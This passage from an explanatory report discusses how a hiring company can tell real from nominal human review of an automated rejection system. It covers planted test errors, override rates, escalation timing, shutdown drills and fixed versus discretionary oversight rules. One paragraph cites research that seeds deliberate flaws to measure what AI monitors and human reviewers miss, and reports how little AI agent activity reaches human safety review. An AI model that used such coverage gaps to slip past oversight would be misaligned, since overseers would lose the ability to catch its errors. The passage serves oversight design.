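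- If the system becomes much more accurate, the board reconsiders whether a recruiter must see every British rejection.

The last change could mean that full review adds more errors than it removes. If only 22 of the 1,100 rejections were wrong, the same recruiters would correct about 13 of them and wrongly overturn about 32 others, raising the total from 22 errors to 41. The board might still prefer full review if it gives enough weight to wrongful rejections. In Ireland, the company would need a person to decide in any case, unless it had a legal ground for automating the rejections.

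### How to tell real review from nominal review

*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls nominal review "fictional human oversight" and proposes minimum review budgets and several indicators. The company could apply the indicators as follows.

| Measure | What the company records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Share of known wrongful rejections that recruiters reverse | Recruiters may learn to recognise the test files |
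| Time per case | Median time, and the number of files waiting | Time spent does not prove attention |
| Quality of overrides | Share that a second recruiter confirms without seeing the first decision | It misses the errors nobody reversed |
| Escalations | Problems reported, and how long each took to fix | Staff may be afraid to report |
| Power to change outcomes | Share of reversed rejections that led to an interview | It misses objections that staff never raised |

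Planted errors provide the most direct evidence, but it matters where they are placed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes placing deliberate flaws across all the activity of a developer's AI agents and measuring the share that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss. It reports that less than 0.01 per cent of agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review, so testing the reviewers alone would cover very little of it. The hiring company should likewise submit some test applications at the start of the process. If it added them only to the recruiters' queue, it would not discover that the form had turned away someone with a valid foreign certificate.

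*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that a person who never overrides a machine with known errors is not reviewing. The same reasoning applies when recruiters override some decisions, because they cannot have caught more errors than the number of decisions they overrode. Suppose rechecks suggest that 425 of the week's 5,500 rejections were wrong, and recruiters overrode 85. Even if all 85 overrides were right, recruiters caught only one error in five, a far smaller share than in the trial. But a high override rate does not prove that recruiters are reviewing well. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining correction rates with close reading of individual cases.

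Escalations achieve little if nobody acts on them, as Colleen Taylor found with Robodebt. The company should record when a fault began, when someone reported it, when a manager examined it and when the vendor fixed it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides delays in a similar way and warns that a surge of alerts can lengthen them considerably.

The number of appeals is also a poor measure, because applicants may not know the procedure or may fear that complaining will count against them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* suggests also looking at how accessible the procedure is, how long it takes, how often it leads to a correction and whether the same problem recurs. Someone who did not make the original decision should re-examine the case, which at the hiring company means a different recruiter.

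The company also needs to practise stopping the system, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends timing this in exercises. If the only technician who can switch off the scoring is on holiday, it is better to find out in a drill than after a faulty update.

### Fixed categories or case-by-case judgement

The company's decision depended on many judgements, and at several points managers could have chosen a cheaper option, such as calling the British safeguards sufficient, setting the pass mark at 25 per cent or allowing one minute per file. A critic would prefer a fixed rule, such as "a person decides every rejection from a job", because organisations that judge each case themselves tend to find reasons to choose the cheapest option. Punzi and colleagues similarly argue that non-binding AI principles leave organisations broad discretion and can lead to uneven protection.

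Regulators sometimes prefer a broad rule too. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* discusses automated decisions, such as freezing a bank account, that seriously affect some people but not others. The draft guidance encourages organisations to apply the legal safeguards to everyone unless they are confident they can separate the two groups accurately. This makes it harder to save money by declaring a particular decision minor.

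One argument against fixed categories is that systems in the same category can need different oversight. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to fit oversight to the type of AI and the decision. A fixed rule could require recruiters to check every rejection by a very accurate system, even where they would add more errors than they removed. The rule also wouldn't require anyone to test the recruiters, so a company could comply even if they checked 300 files an hour. Fixed categories still leave room for discretion, because someone has to decide which category a system belongs to. In Canada's scheme, a few points on a questionnaire can determine whether a person makes the final decision.

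The critic is right that incentives matter, and they can be strong. In this case, nearly all the money the company hoped to save came from skipping the review. A fixed minimum of oversight, with discretion only to add more, would answer most of the critic's objection. Reducing the minimum should require new test results and approval from people whose budgets would not benefit. At the hiring company, the head of recruitment could order extra checks, but only the directors, with the ethics board's written opinion, could let the system reject someone without a recruiter's decision.
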